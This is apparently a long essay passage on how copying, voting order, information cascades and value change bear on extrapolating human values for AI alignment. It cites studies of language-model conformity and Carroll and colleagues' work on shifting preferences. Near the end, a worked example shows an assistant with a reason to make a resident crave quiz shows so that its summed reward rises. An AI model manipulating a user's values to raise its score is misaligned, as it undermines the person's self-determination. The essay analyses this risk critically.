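The Bern students then gave their opinions on five political questions. When everyone else said that trade unions should have more power, 72% agreed, compared with 29% when everyone else said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap compares students pushed in opposite directions, so pressure in one direction probably moved people less. The students also answered in front of the group, about issues that many of them might never have thought through, so we can't tell how many still held a new opinion afterwards.

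### When a majority is probably right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose that a question has a right answer and a wrong one, and that each of three judges independently has a 60% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any one judge. With 105 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

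Copying removes most of this advantage. If the 105 people form five equal blocs, and everyone in a bloc copies the same independent judge, there are only five independent opinions, and the majority is right about 68% of the time. An observer who treated the 105 votes as independent would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

Independence helps only if the judges are better than a coin toss. If each of the 105 has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The five blocs would do better, at about 32%, because copying brings the majority's accuracy closer to that of a single judge, whether the judges are good or bad.

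Conformist copying can be sensible for one person but harmful for a town. A newcomer who wants to know whether the river floods in spring should ask several residents and go with the majority. But if everyone before her did the same, their answers contain little more information than the first few people had, and those people may have known no more than anyone else.

It is harder to say whether people do better than a coin toss on moral questions. Most free people in ancient Athens accepted slavery, and polling more of them would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. The residents could also share an error because they grew up with the same stories about farms, even if they had never discussed the subject. The builder can record their views before they hear one another, but that doesn't remove the influence of their shared upbringing.

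### Which biases could track moral truth

A way of copying others' moral views tracks the truth if it would have been less likely to give people a view had that view been false. If morality is objective, as moral realists think, even a well-informed and unanimous town could be wrong. Many anti-realists think moral truths depend on what people value. On one such view, copying tracks the truth if it brings a resident closer to what she would accept if she knew the facts and reflected carefully.

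By either standard, conformist copying can lead a person to the truth only if the people she copies have judged partly for themselves and are reasonably good at judging. An anti-realist can more easily believe this of people who share her values, because what they accept on reflection is some evidence of what she would accept.

Prestige is a useful guide when it rests on the kind of track record McGrath describes. But residents may also respect a man because his father owned the valley, and that gives them little reason to share his opinions.

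Payoff copying favors practices that benefit the people who adopt them. If herders who vaccinate their cattle lose fewer of them, that is good evidence that the vaccines work. It is poor evidence that herding is morally acceptable, because any suffering it causes the cattle lowers the herders' income only if it makes the animals less productive. Payoffs are more informative about rules people need to live together. If villages that punish theft prosper and others collapse, that is a reason to think the rule is good for them.

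Content bias depends on what makes an idea appealing. People may remember an argument because it explains a great deal, or a story because it is revolting. The philosopher Shaun Nichols compared a sixteenth-century book of manners by Erasmus with modern etiquette, and found that rules against disgusting behaviour were more likely to have survived than other rules. Disgust at spitting may have protected people from disease, although they knew nothing about germs. But people can feel disgust at foreigners or their food too. In the town, a film of a bloody killing floor might spread faster than accurate figures on how often stunning fails, and so might a rumour that people who refuse meat are filthy.

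### Convergence and debunking

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that history gives us evidence for moral realism. Over the past few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women. These changes concern different questions and occurred in cultures with very different traditions, but they all go in a broadly liberal direction. Huemer argues that the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually come to see this.

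The copying biases suggest another explanation. Rich and powerful countries adopted many of these values early, and others may have imitated them because of their wealth or prestige. If a hundred countries followed the lead of five, their agreement is little better as evidence than agreement among the five would be. Huemer can fairly reply that this doesn't explain why the leading countries became more liberal in the first place. But security, trade or the political strength of the people who had suffered might explain that without any perception of moral truth. Convergence would be better evidence if it had happened among societies that had no contact with one another.

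In a 2006 paper, Sharon Street uses the origin of our values to argue against moral realism, the view that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection strongly shaped what people value. For example, parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. A realist has to explain how this process relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were anywhere near correct. A realist could instead say that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths, but Street thinks this is a bad scientific hypothesis. Caring for children explains why these parents left more descendants, and adding that such care is truly good explains nothing further. Street concludes that moral truths must depend on our attitudes.

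Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare debunking of this kind to learning that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. You should stop trusting the belief, though it could still be true. They distinguish global arguments, which cast doubt on all our values, from local ones, which cast doubt on only some, and consider the global ones less plausible.

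Both camps in the town can make local arguments. A critic of farming can say that people rank humans above animals because evolution made them favour their own group. A farmer can say that people pity calves because they evolved to respond to the large eyes of babies. Similar arguments apply to beliefs that people copy from others. If the herder's daughter learns that she would have believed the opposite had she grown up two valleys away, she has a reason to look for better support for her view.

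Anti-realists can't ignore these arguments either. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes wasting food is always wrong. Suppose moral truth is whatever her own values would lead her to accept after full reflection, and she would give up this belief once she learned how it evolved. Its origin then counts against it by her own standards.

This matters for CEV because modelled people who "knew more" would know where their values came from. Dale and Saad point out that debunking could affect which extrapolations are coherent, and even whose preferences should go into them. They also warn that an AI that learned to reject prejudice against animals as a tribal instinct might take the method too far and reject the special importance of friends and family. They therefore prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much, since people can correct an omission later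 but may not survive a catastrophe.

One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if a majority or all of its members agreed. The members might have to vote without debating, to prevent groupthink. In a small example, the members are three copies of GPT-4, each trained to argue from a different moral theory. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but copies of one model may share the same mistakes, in which case three votes would be little more reliable than one.

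### Competing to be good

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, has a darker view of moral change. He thinks that people compete for status by displaying their virtue, and that they often compete over a value that is arbitrary or a historical accident. The competition then magnifies that value, sometimes to an absurd degree, while feeling like moral progress to the people taking part. His example is filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, in China. The standard rose over time, until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

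Competition could push either camp in the town to similar extremes. Critics of farming might compete by giving up meat, then milk, then walking anywhere they might step on a beetle. Herders might compete in generosity, until a respectable family has to slaughter three animals for every guest. If the modelled people "had grown up farther together", this competition would have had more time to escalate.

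One reply is that extreme standards of this kind go beyond what most of the people involved would choose, and that less fear and coercion would reduce them. Dai answers that people often take part wholeheartedly, with no inner conflict. But their apparent enthusiasm may not be good evidence of this, since crowds may also cheer a dictator because it is dangerous not to.

Another reply is that the desire for a good reputation also spreads cooperation. If people prefer to help those who are known to help others, generous people do well, and others have a reason to imitate them. Dai's worry and this reply can both be true, because a community can admire useful behaviour as easily as useless behaviour. The broth was meant to help the parent, but it would not have cured anyone and it injured the child.

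The builder could ask the residents whether they would welcome an agreement that let everyone relax the standard by the same amount. Families in China made a similar agreement when they joined the pledges against foot-binding. If the herders would all be glad to slaughter one animal for each guest instead of three, competition, not hospitality, explains the other two. But the test won't detect a standard that people have come to love for its own sake, and those cases worry Dai most.

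### Societies of language models

Researchers have begun to simulate such processes with language models in place of people. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) put eight agents in a text-based world of hunter-gatherers, where they could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. There were two agents of each moral type: universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who returned the favour, kin-focused agents helped only their families, and selfish agents helped nobody. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

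| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that evolution favours cooperation. They think universal agents did well when types were hidden because these agents could not be mistaken for enemies and so quickly gained good reputations. That supports the more hopeful view of reputation only weakly, because there were just four runs in that setting, and when food was plentiful, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones.

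The simulation also doesn't test copying. Agents inherited their parents' moral type and couldn't change it, so a type could spread only if its members survived and had children. Status competition over an arbitrary value couldn't arise. The model behind the agents was also trained on human writing, which contains many stories in which people benefit from cooperating. The results are a source of hypotheses about people that researchers would have to test on real societies.

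Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested conformity more directly. They told a language model that it had answered yes or no to a question, such as whether it valued the benefits of green energy for society. They then told it what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, without giving any reasons, and asked for its final answer.

An agent's chance of switching stayed low while few peers disagreed, rose steeply past a tipping point, and then levelled off. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, the tipping point averaged about 74% of peers disagreeing. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it was 40% to 50%, so a minority could be enough. In Boyd and Richerson's formula, it is always 50%. A town of Gemini agents would tend to stay divided for longer, while a town of GPT-4o-mini agents could adopt a view that most of them had rejected.

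Gemini also changed its answer more readily in one direction than the other. On questions about values, it switched from "yes" to "no" only when about 85% of its peers disagreed, but from "no" to "yes" at 63%. On questions about attitudes, such as whether it had positive feelings about green energy, the pattern was reversed: it switched from "yes" to "no" at 63% and from "no" to "yes" at 93%. In networks of 100 agents answering one of the attitude questions, a "no" majority of 80% converted everyone in every run, but in three of the ten network layouts a "yes" majority of the same size never did.

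Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results are more useful as a warning to a builder who fills the town with language models than as evidence about humans, since the two researchers make no claims about how humans behave. She would have to check whether the town reached the same view with a different model, and whether that view changed when she asked "Is farming animals acceptable?" instead of "Is farming animals wrong?"

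## Order effects and path dependence

The order of the builder's questions can matter as much as their wording. When the order changes what one person thinks, psychologists call it an order effect. A group is path-dependent if it would reach a different outcome had events happened in a different order, even with the same starting values and information. An order effect usually means that a person's opinions are inconsistent, but a group can be path-dependent even if each member's opinions are perfectly consistent.

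### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, you can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path, which kills him. Most people think pushing him is wrong, but many would accept diverting the boxcar.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. Among the philosophers, 54% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. People who had just condemned pushing tended to condemn flipping the switch too, but people who had just approved of flipping the switch still refused to approve of pushing. The other two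 groups shifted about as much, and so did philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics.

The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse, since his body is what stops the boxcar. In a blog post about the study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether bad luck makes a person more blameworthy. The doctrine was endorsed by 70% of philosophers when both orders favoured treating paired cases differently, compared with 28% when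 both favoured treating them alike. Every philosopher had read all the cases before being asked about the doctrine. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them picked a principle to justify judgements that the order had already shaped.

Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. They tested people with graduate degrees, 497 in philosophy and 921 in other subjects. They asked half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average if they saw it first and 4.2 if they saw it second. The instructions roughly doubled the time people took but didn't detectably reduce the order effect. Philosophers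 who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no less affected than the rest.

In the later study, though, the order of the cases didn't detectably change which principles the philosophers accepted. Double effect was endorsed by 59% of those who saw Switch first and 62% of those who saw it second. This study left out the cases about luck, so the earlier result may depend on the setting. The effect of order on judgements of particular cases is much better supported.

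The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that someone who answers the second case differently may have learned something from the first. Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn much about trolley problems from a short questionnaire. Horne and Livengood also point out that order can itself be evidence, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile.

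A builder can separate learning from a mere order effect by asking the residents again after they have heard everything. If two copies of a resident have the same information but still disagree because one visited the sanctuary before the farm, the order has changed their views in some way other than by informing them. Letting the residents think faster may not remove the effect. Fifteen seconds of reflection didn't remove it in philosophers, though that tells us little about what years of thought would do.

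### Three members who never change their minds

Three members of the town council consider three statements. Ada accepts all of them. Ben thinks that the animals suffer but that this doesn't make farming wrong. Cora thinks farming would be wrong if the animals suffered, but she thinks they don't.

| | These animals suffer | If they suffer, farming them is wrong | Farming them is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
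| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group's majority can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each member is consistent. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) analyses what happens when such a group decides one proposition at a time and earlier decisions bind later ones. If the earlier decisions imply an answer, the group accepts it, whatever the majority thinks. Otherwise it follows the majority. For example, a government that has promised not to raise taxes may have to turn down spending that it would otherwise have approved.

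The council can take the three statements in six orders, which lead to three different results:

| Decided last | What the council ends up accepting | Whose opinions these are |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | The animals suffer, suffering would make farming wrong, and farming is wrong | Ada's |
| The principle linking suffering to wrongness | The animals suffer, but that doesn't make farming wrong, and it isn't wrong | Ben's |
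| Whether the animals suffer | Suffering would make farming wrong, but farming isn't wrong, so the animals don't suffer | Cora's |

Whoever set the order decided which member's opinions became the council's, even though nobody lied, threatened anyone or changed their mind. In the last row, the council concludes that the animals don't suffer, although two of its three members think they do and the council hasn't looked at a single animal.

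List proves that a sequence of decisions can lead to contradictory results if and only if the opinions that go into it are inconsistent. One person can avoid this by making her opinions consistent. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use the same model to explain why the way a choice is presented affects what a person chooses. For example, someone may be inclined to think that flipping the switch is fine, that pushing is wrong, and that there is no moral difference between the two. She can't keep all three opinions, and if she holds on to her earlier ones, she will give up whichever she considers last.

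A group has no such easy remedy. List shows that no procedure can always avoid path dependence if it counts everyone equally, allows members any consistent set of opinions, and reaches a verdict on every question. If the council required unanimity, it would decide nothing, because Ada, Ben and Cora don't all agree on any of the three statements. Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes would rule out contradictory results on three linked questions, but the order of voting could still determine whether the group reached a verdict.

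Majority voting also gives consistent opinions if people disagree along a single line. If an odd number of residents can stand in a row so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all at one end, then the majority's opinions are those of the person in the middle, and they are consistent if hers are. Ada, Ben and Cora can't stand in such a row. List suggests that people might come to agree on what they disagree about, even if they don't agree on the answer. Growing up together could help, though it wouldn't make anyone's opinions more accurate.

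### Following the first two speakers

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how sensible people can all make the same mistake by following one another. Economists now call this an information cascade.

Suppose the town's 100 residents say in turn whether they think cows grieve for their calves. Each has a private impression, and everyone knows that these impressions are equally reliable and slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Each resident hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them.

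1. The first resident reports her own impression.
2. The second does too. If his impression differs from hers, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume that he trusts his own.
3. If the first two agree, the third has two impressions on one side and at most one, his own, on the other. He sensibly agrees with them, whatever his own impression is.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have agreed anyway, so she learns nothing from his answer. She is in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her.

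If the first two people to answer disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two are in the same position as the first two. The first pair to agree therefore decides what everyone after them says.

Now suppose 60 residents have the impression that cows grieve and 40 have the impression that they don't. If they speak in a random order, a given pair will both say that cows grieve about 36% of the time, and both say that they don't about 16% of the time. In about three orders out of ten, the town therefore becomes almost unanimous in the minority's view. If the residents had written down their impressions before anyone spoke, the builder would have seen the 60-to-40 split every time.

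A cascade is also fragile, because it depends on two people's impressions. One good public study of cows could reverse it. Cascades are therefore less worrying for questions that the "knew more" condition can settle than for moral questions, where such a study may be impossible.

### Running history again

Researchers have run small experiments several times over, which nobody can do with a society's moral history. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported on a website where more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", each of which also showed how often its earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

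When people could see the download counts, the popular songs became more popular, and it was harder to predict which songs would become popular. One song ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that people liked most when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. Quality seemed to set limits on a song's success, but within those limits its success depended a lot on what the first few visitors chose.

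Michael Macy and colleagues used the same method to study political opinions in 2019. They asked several thousand Democrats and Republicans about unfamiliar issues on which neither party had a settled position. In some worlds, people could see which party's supporters had been more favourable so far. The parties developed large differences in these worlds, but they often swapped sides from one world to another. The parties differed much less where people couldn't see this information.

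Both experiments asked people for quick choices on questions they had probably never considered, so they can't show that the parties would swap sides on abortion, or that a town's view of slaughter depends on who speaks first. But people in one of Macy's worlds could easily have believed, wrongly, that their party's position followed from its principles. A builder who ran her extrapolation model only once could make the same mistake about its result.

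### Whether reflection would converge

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches how advanced AI could affect the future, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that accidents of order would matter less the longer people reflected. They accept that superintelligent advisers could correct many factual errors and bad inferences, and that these may cause much apparent moral disagreement. But they think people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting could still reach very different moral views without making any such mistakes.

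They compare reflection to a walk that is partly random. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction puts them far apart. People today have done little moral reflection, so their broad agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. They also agree partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases, but if technology let them design the best possible life, they might design very different ones.

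Forethought also offers two alternatives to Huemer's explanation of past convergence. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them industrialised first and won wars, or because those values suited industrial economies. Neither explanation is a reason to expect the convergence to continue.

The comparison with a random walk depends on whether anything pulls the walker back. If a person takes steps of equal size to the left or right at random, she will typically be about 10 steps from her starting point after 100 steps, and about 100 away after 10,000. But if each step also brings her a tenth of the way back towards some fixed point, she will typically stay within two or three steps of that point, however long she walks. Good evidence could pull moral reflection back in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism is therefore justified only if moral reflection has no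 such pull, or if what pulls it back differs from person to person.

In a joint extrapolation, the residents may also pull one another together. Suppose 100 of them walk at random, and each step also brings each person a tenth of the way towards the group's average position rather than towards a fixed point. After 10,000 steps they will still be close together, typically two or three steps from the average. But the average will typically have moved about 10 steps, and in another run it might have moved the other way. The builder therefore has to compare runs, because close agreement within one run doesn't show that the residents would agree on the same thing in another.

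### Arbitrary or illegitimate

A view that depends on order may still be worth keeping. People speak the language they do because of where they were born, and a man loves his wife partly because he met her before he met anyone else he might have married. Such accidents would not be a reason for an extrapolation to discard what people value. The man can love his wife without claiming that everyone should, or believing that he would have loved her in every possible history.

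The claim that farming is wrong is different, because it is meant to apply to everyone and the AI might act on it. If the residents would have reached the opposite view with equal care had two speakers spoken in the reverse order, their confidence is poor evidence for either view. The same would be true if a skilled speaker could have talked them into either. But that doesn't make either view false or mean that anyone acquired it improperly.

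Some orders are faulty, however. A cascade hides most of what the residents know, and the builder can prevent that by collecting their impressions first. A resident who hears the reply to an argument before the argument may not understand either. The builder should correct such faults before treating the remaining orders as equally good.

It makes little difference whether someone chose the order to get a particular result. Ben's opinions are no worse as a conclusion if the chair arranged the agenda to reach them than if she ordered it at random. A builder who runs the model only once also chooses an order, even if she doesn't mean to.

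### What to do with several end points

The builder could run the model in many orders and let the AI act only on what the results have in common. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where spread is large and wait for humanity to decide. Sometimes the order won't matter. In one of his examples, you don't know whether you will live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but if you were a nicer person you would predictably move to Australia.

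The drawback is that few verdicts may remain. Ada's, Ben's and Cora's opinions have no verdict in common, so the AI would have nothing to act on. Even if nearly every order gave the same answer to a question, a single run that gave a different one could block that answer.

Adopting the views the council reaches in most orders, instead of only those it reaches in all of them, doesn't help. Four of the six orders lead it to accept that the animals suffer, four lead it to accept the principle, and only two lead it to conclude that farming is wrong. These are the same proportions as in the original vote, so the builder again has a majority for each premise and a majority against the conclusion.

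Partial agreement between runs can still justify caution. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, if most runs ended with residents who treasured the old herding skills, the AI might do nothing to promote herding but make sure somebody recorded the skills before they disappeared.

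Choosing an order by principle would give the AI more to act on. It seems reasonable to take facts before moral conclusions, since whether a calf suffers doesn't depend on whether anyone wants to eat it. This rules out the orders that lead to Cora's opinions, but two of the remaining orders lead to Ada's and one to Ben's. To choose between those two sets of opinions, the builder has to decide whether the council should settle its principles before it judges farming.

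Deciding on principles first ensures that the council has reasons for its conclusion. But people are sometimes more certain about a case than about any principle, as an abolitionist might be about slavery, and they are right to reject a principle that conflicts with that judgment. The rule also favours whoever chooses the premises. If the council voted instead on whether herding families need their cattle, and on whether that need would make farming acceptable, the same pattern of votes would commit it to accepting farming even though two members oppose it. List adds that a fixed order still leaves people a reason to vote dishonestly. With the conclusion last, Ben could save farming by pretending to believe that the animals don't suffer. An AI that already knew his real opinion would not have this problem.

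It would also be better not to vote on the facts at all. If everyone in the model learns that the animals do suffer, Cora's principle implies that farming is wrong. If she accepts that, two of the three members accept all three statements, and the order of the votes no longer matters. But she might instead give up her principle and agree with Ben. The majority would again be consistent, but it would reach the opposite conclusion. The council's answer would then depend on whether Cora was more attached to her principle or to her belief that farming is acceptable, and that might depend on which she had thought about first.

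When neither more facts nor a defensible order settles a question, the builder may have to accept that several end points are equally legitimate. Alexy's "discursively possible" norms are like this, and Joe Carlsmith raises a similar possibility about different idealized versions of a single person. The AI could then describe the end points to the living residents and let them choose, although the order of its descriptions might affect their choice.

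People can also trade without agreeing. Forethought thinks that if outstanding futures are hard to reach, humanity is most likely to reach one through partial agreement and compromise between groups with different values. The critics of farming might accept continued herding if the herders give up the practices that cause the most suffering. But the terms would depend partly on which side could more easily wait, and the slaughterhouse would stay open until they reached a deal.

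## Value changes that endorse themselves

If the builder lets the living residents choose between several end points, she is relying on their approval. An endorsement test of a change in values relies on approval too, and the builder could ask for it at four points:

- **Before:** The person approves in advance, knowing what the change will do to her.
- **After:** She approves once the change has happened.
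- **Both:** She approves in advance and again afterwards.
- **At every step:** The change happens gradually, and whoever she has become by then approves the next step.

Suppose someone slips a pill into a woman's tea. It makes her love herding and also makes her glad that she loves it. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses a different kind of change, in which the fox in the fable stops wanting some grapes because he can't reach them. In a third case, a young planter in 1830 thinks that anyone who opposes slavery betrays his family. Ten years later he is an abolitionist, although in 1830 he would have refused to become one.

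| Test | The pill | The fox | The planter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Rejects | Probably rejects | Rejects, wrongly |
| After | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts |
| Both | Rejects | Probably rejects | Rejects, wrongly |
| At every step | Rejects if it works at once | May accept, wrongly | May accept |

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change doesn't rule out the pill, because the pill makes them approve. Asking them beforehand does rule it out, but also rules out the planter's change and that of anyone else who would once have regarded their later views as corrupt. Requiring approval both before and after rules out these changes too. It is less clear whether the fox would approve beforehand. While he is hungry he wants the grapes rather than a smaller appetite, though he might welcome a smaller appetite if he knew he would never reach them.

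The planter's change of values can pass the step-by-step test. Perhaps he read an abolitionist pamphlet in order to refute it, then agreed to check one of its claims, then refused to sell a child away from her mother. He could have approved of each step as he came to it. But the test might also accept a slower pill that takes a month to work and makes the woman approve of the change first. She would have to agree only to the first day's dose, which would make her a little more willing to take the second.

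### Many acceptable steps

In a 2012 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be almost entirely himself, so he might accept. When he gets the same offer again, it troubles him slightly less. If each pill removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, he has about 37% of it left after a hundred pills and 5% after three hundred. He approves of each pill when he takes it, even though at the start he would never have agreed to take three hundred at once.

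Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to decide in advance where to stop, and to arrange something that will hold him to it. A builder could copy this by letting each person, as they were at the start, veto the end point. But the planter would have vetoed his own conversion, which also happened in small steps.

The money gave Gandhi a reason to take the pills but no reason to think murder less bad, whereas the planter learned things that counted against slavery. A builder who asks only whether each man approved of each step will miss this difference.

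### Wanting what is available

Philosophers call the fox's indifference to the grapes an adaptive preference. Elster distinguished it from a deliberate effort to want less, as when a Stoic trains himself not to care about wealth. The fox's desire fades without his choosing it, and perhaps without his noticing.

Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning, and suggested that adaptation is easier to reverse. If the fox wants the grapes as soon as they are within reach, he had only adapted to doing without them. A man who moves to the city and learns to like it will often still prefer it when he is free to go back.

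Years of not being believed may have taught the slaughterhouse worker to expect little. To check, the builder could put him in a town where people do believe him and see whether he starts to ask for more. If he does, she shouldn't treat his earlier contentment as what he really wanted. If he doesn't, she still can't conclude that he was content all along, because a desire suppressed for decades may not come back.

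The check could also be unfair to people who are happy with lives that others pity. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued that the idea of adaptive preferences doesn't justify ignoring disabled people who speak well of their own lives. They may know something about those lives that other people don't.

### Two scholars with the same values

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of approving of one's own desires. People have desires, such as wanting a drug, and they also have desires about those desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that this craving did not move him to act, while a willing addict is glad of the craving. Frankfurt held that the unwilling addict doesn't take the drug of his own free will. CEV reduces Fred's hatred on similar grounds, because Fred disowns it.

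The pill in the tea changes both kinds of desire, so the woman who drinks it resembles a willing addict. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He thought it mattered whether a person identifies with a desire, but not how that came about. Gary Watson objected that desires about desires are still only desires, and asked why they should have any special authority.

In a story by Alfred Mele, Ann and Beth are colleagues with the same values. Ann acquired hers over many years, through her own reflection and effort. Beth acquired hers when her dean had her turned into a tireless scholar by brainwashers who used Ann as their model. They now want the same things and approve of the same desires, so no test of their present attitudes can tell them apart. Yet most people think Ann governs her own life in a way that Beth doesn't. Mele concludes that a person's history matters to whether she governs her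 own life.

John Christman turned this thought into a test in 1991 and later revised it. Roughly, a desire is your own if you would not reject the way you acquired it after learning about it and reflecting reasonably well, without self-deception or anything else that would cloud your judgement. A man who learns that a newspaper invented the crimes that made him hate immigrants may reject the hatred. An abolitionist who remembers that he went to his first meeting to impress a girl will probably keep his view.

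Beth is a harder case for Christman because she might hear the whole story and thank the dean. Christman can dismiss her thanks if the brainwashing damaged her ability to reflect. But if it changed only her values, she reasons as well as Ann does and is still grateful, because she judges by her new values.

This objection applies well beyond brainwashing. People's history also shapes the attitudes they use to judge it. For example, a school that makes its pupils closed-minded may also teach them to think well of the school.

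One reply is to let people judge a process using the attitudes it didn't change. If Beth has always hated anyone making decisions for her, and the brainwashers didn't touch that attitude, she can still condemn what they did. The planter changed his mind about slavery, but he can assess his conversion using the respect for evidence and dislike of cruelty that he kept. The builder could record which attitudes a process changes and rely on the rest to judge it. This would work well for an afternoon's argument but hardly at all for a childhood, or for centuries of growing up together, because so little would stay the same.

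### Daniel and Elsa

The researcher Nora Ammann calls a similar difficulty for AI design the value change problem. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. She starts from the claims that human values are malleable, that some changes in them seem acceptable while others don't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. The danger of preventing change is easy to overlook. An assistant that learned someone's tastes when she was twenty, and catered to them perfectly from then on, might leave her with no occasion to outgrow them.

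Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both may be equally glad of the change afterwards. For Ammann, the main difference is self-determination, which is how far a person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it.

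Daniel's case also suggests a better way to ask for approval beforehand. He can't yet love jazz for the reasons a jazz lover has, but he can approve of finding out whether there is anything to love. Similarly, the planter of 1830 would have refused to become an abolitionist but might have agreed to check whether a pamphlet was accurate.

Ammann treats her criterion as a starting point. A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann considers this change partly legitimate. Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company wants to hold its users' attention, but leaving is much easier for Finley than for Elsa. Ammann also wants to test her account on parenting and education. An obvious difficulty there is that small children can't direct their upbringing or leave it.

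One of her readers raised another case: people who join a new group often pretend to share its values at first and then come to hold them sincerely, without much choice, and this usually seems fine. The same reader also considered medicines that change what a patient cares about. Taking an antidepressant voluntarily seems legitimate, but if it unexpectedly causes psychosis, the patient's consent to taking it doesn't make the new values legitimate.

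Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Parents having a first child, for example, can't call it off in the middle, though many approve of it both before and after. Ammann saw the appeal of the example but kept her criterion. She would even refuse to press a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had a way to back out, because she would rather miss some good changes than risk much worse ones.

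That caution makes more sense for an AI that acts on living people than for a filter. The builder can let a modelled resident cross the bridge, look at the result and still discard it, as long as she has a reason that doesn't depend on whether she likes where the resident ended up.

### Scoring a change by values that it changes

Micah Carroll and colleagues described the problem mathematically in a 2024 paper. A designer usually gives an AI system a fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system tries to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change over time, partly because of what the system does, so its actions can affect how a person will score things later.

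Suppose an assistant plans ten evenings for a resident who likes novels. She gives an evening with a novel 6 points and an evening of quiz shows 2. If she spends two evenings watching quiz shows, she will crave them, and from then on she will give quiz shows 9 points and novels 3.

| How to score the ten evenings | All novels | All quiz shows |
|---|---|---|
| By her original tastes | 60 | 20 |
| By her tastes on each evening | 60 | 76 |
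| By her final tastes | 60 | 90 |

An assistant that adds up her satisfaction evening by evening has a reason to change her tastes, because two bad evenings lead to eight very good ones. Scoring every evening by her original tastes removes this reason. But if she had asked to learn to enjoy poetry, and the assistant had offered her that instead of quiz shows, the scores could be exactly the same, and the same rule would stop the assistant from helping her.

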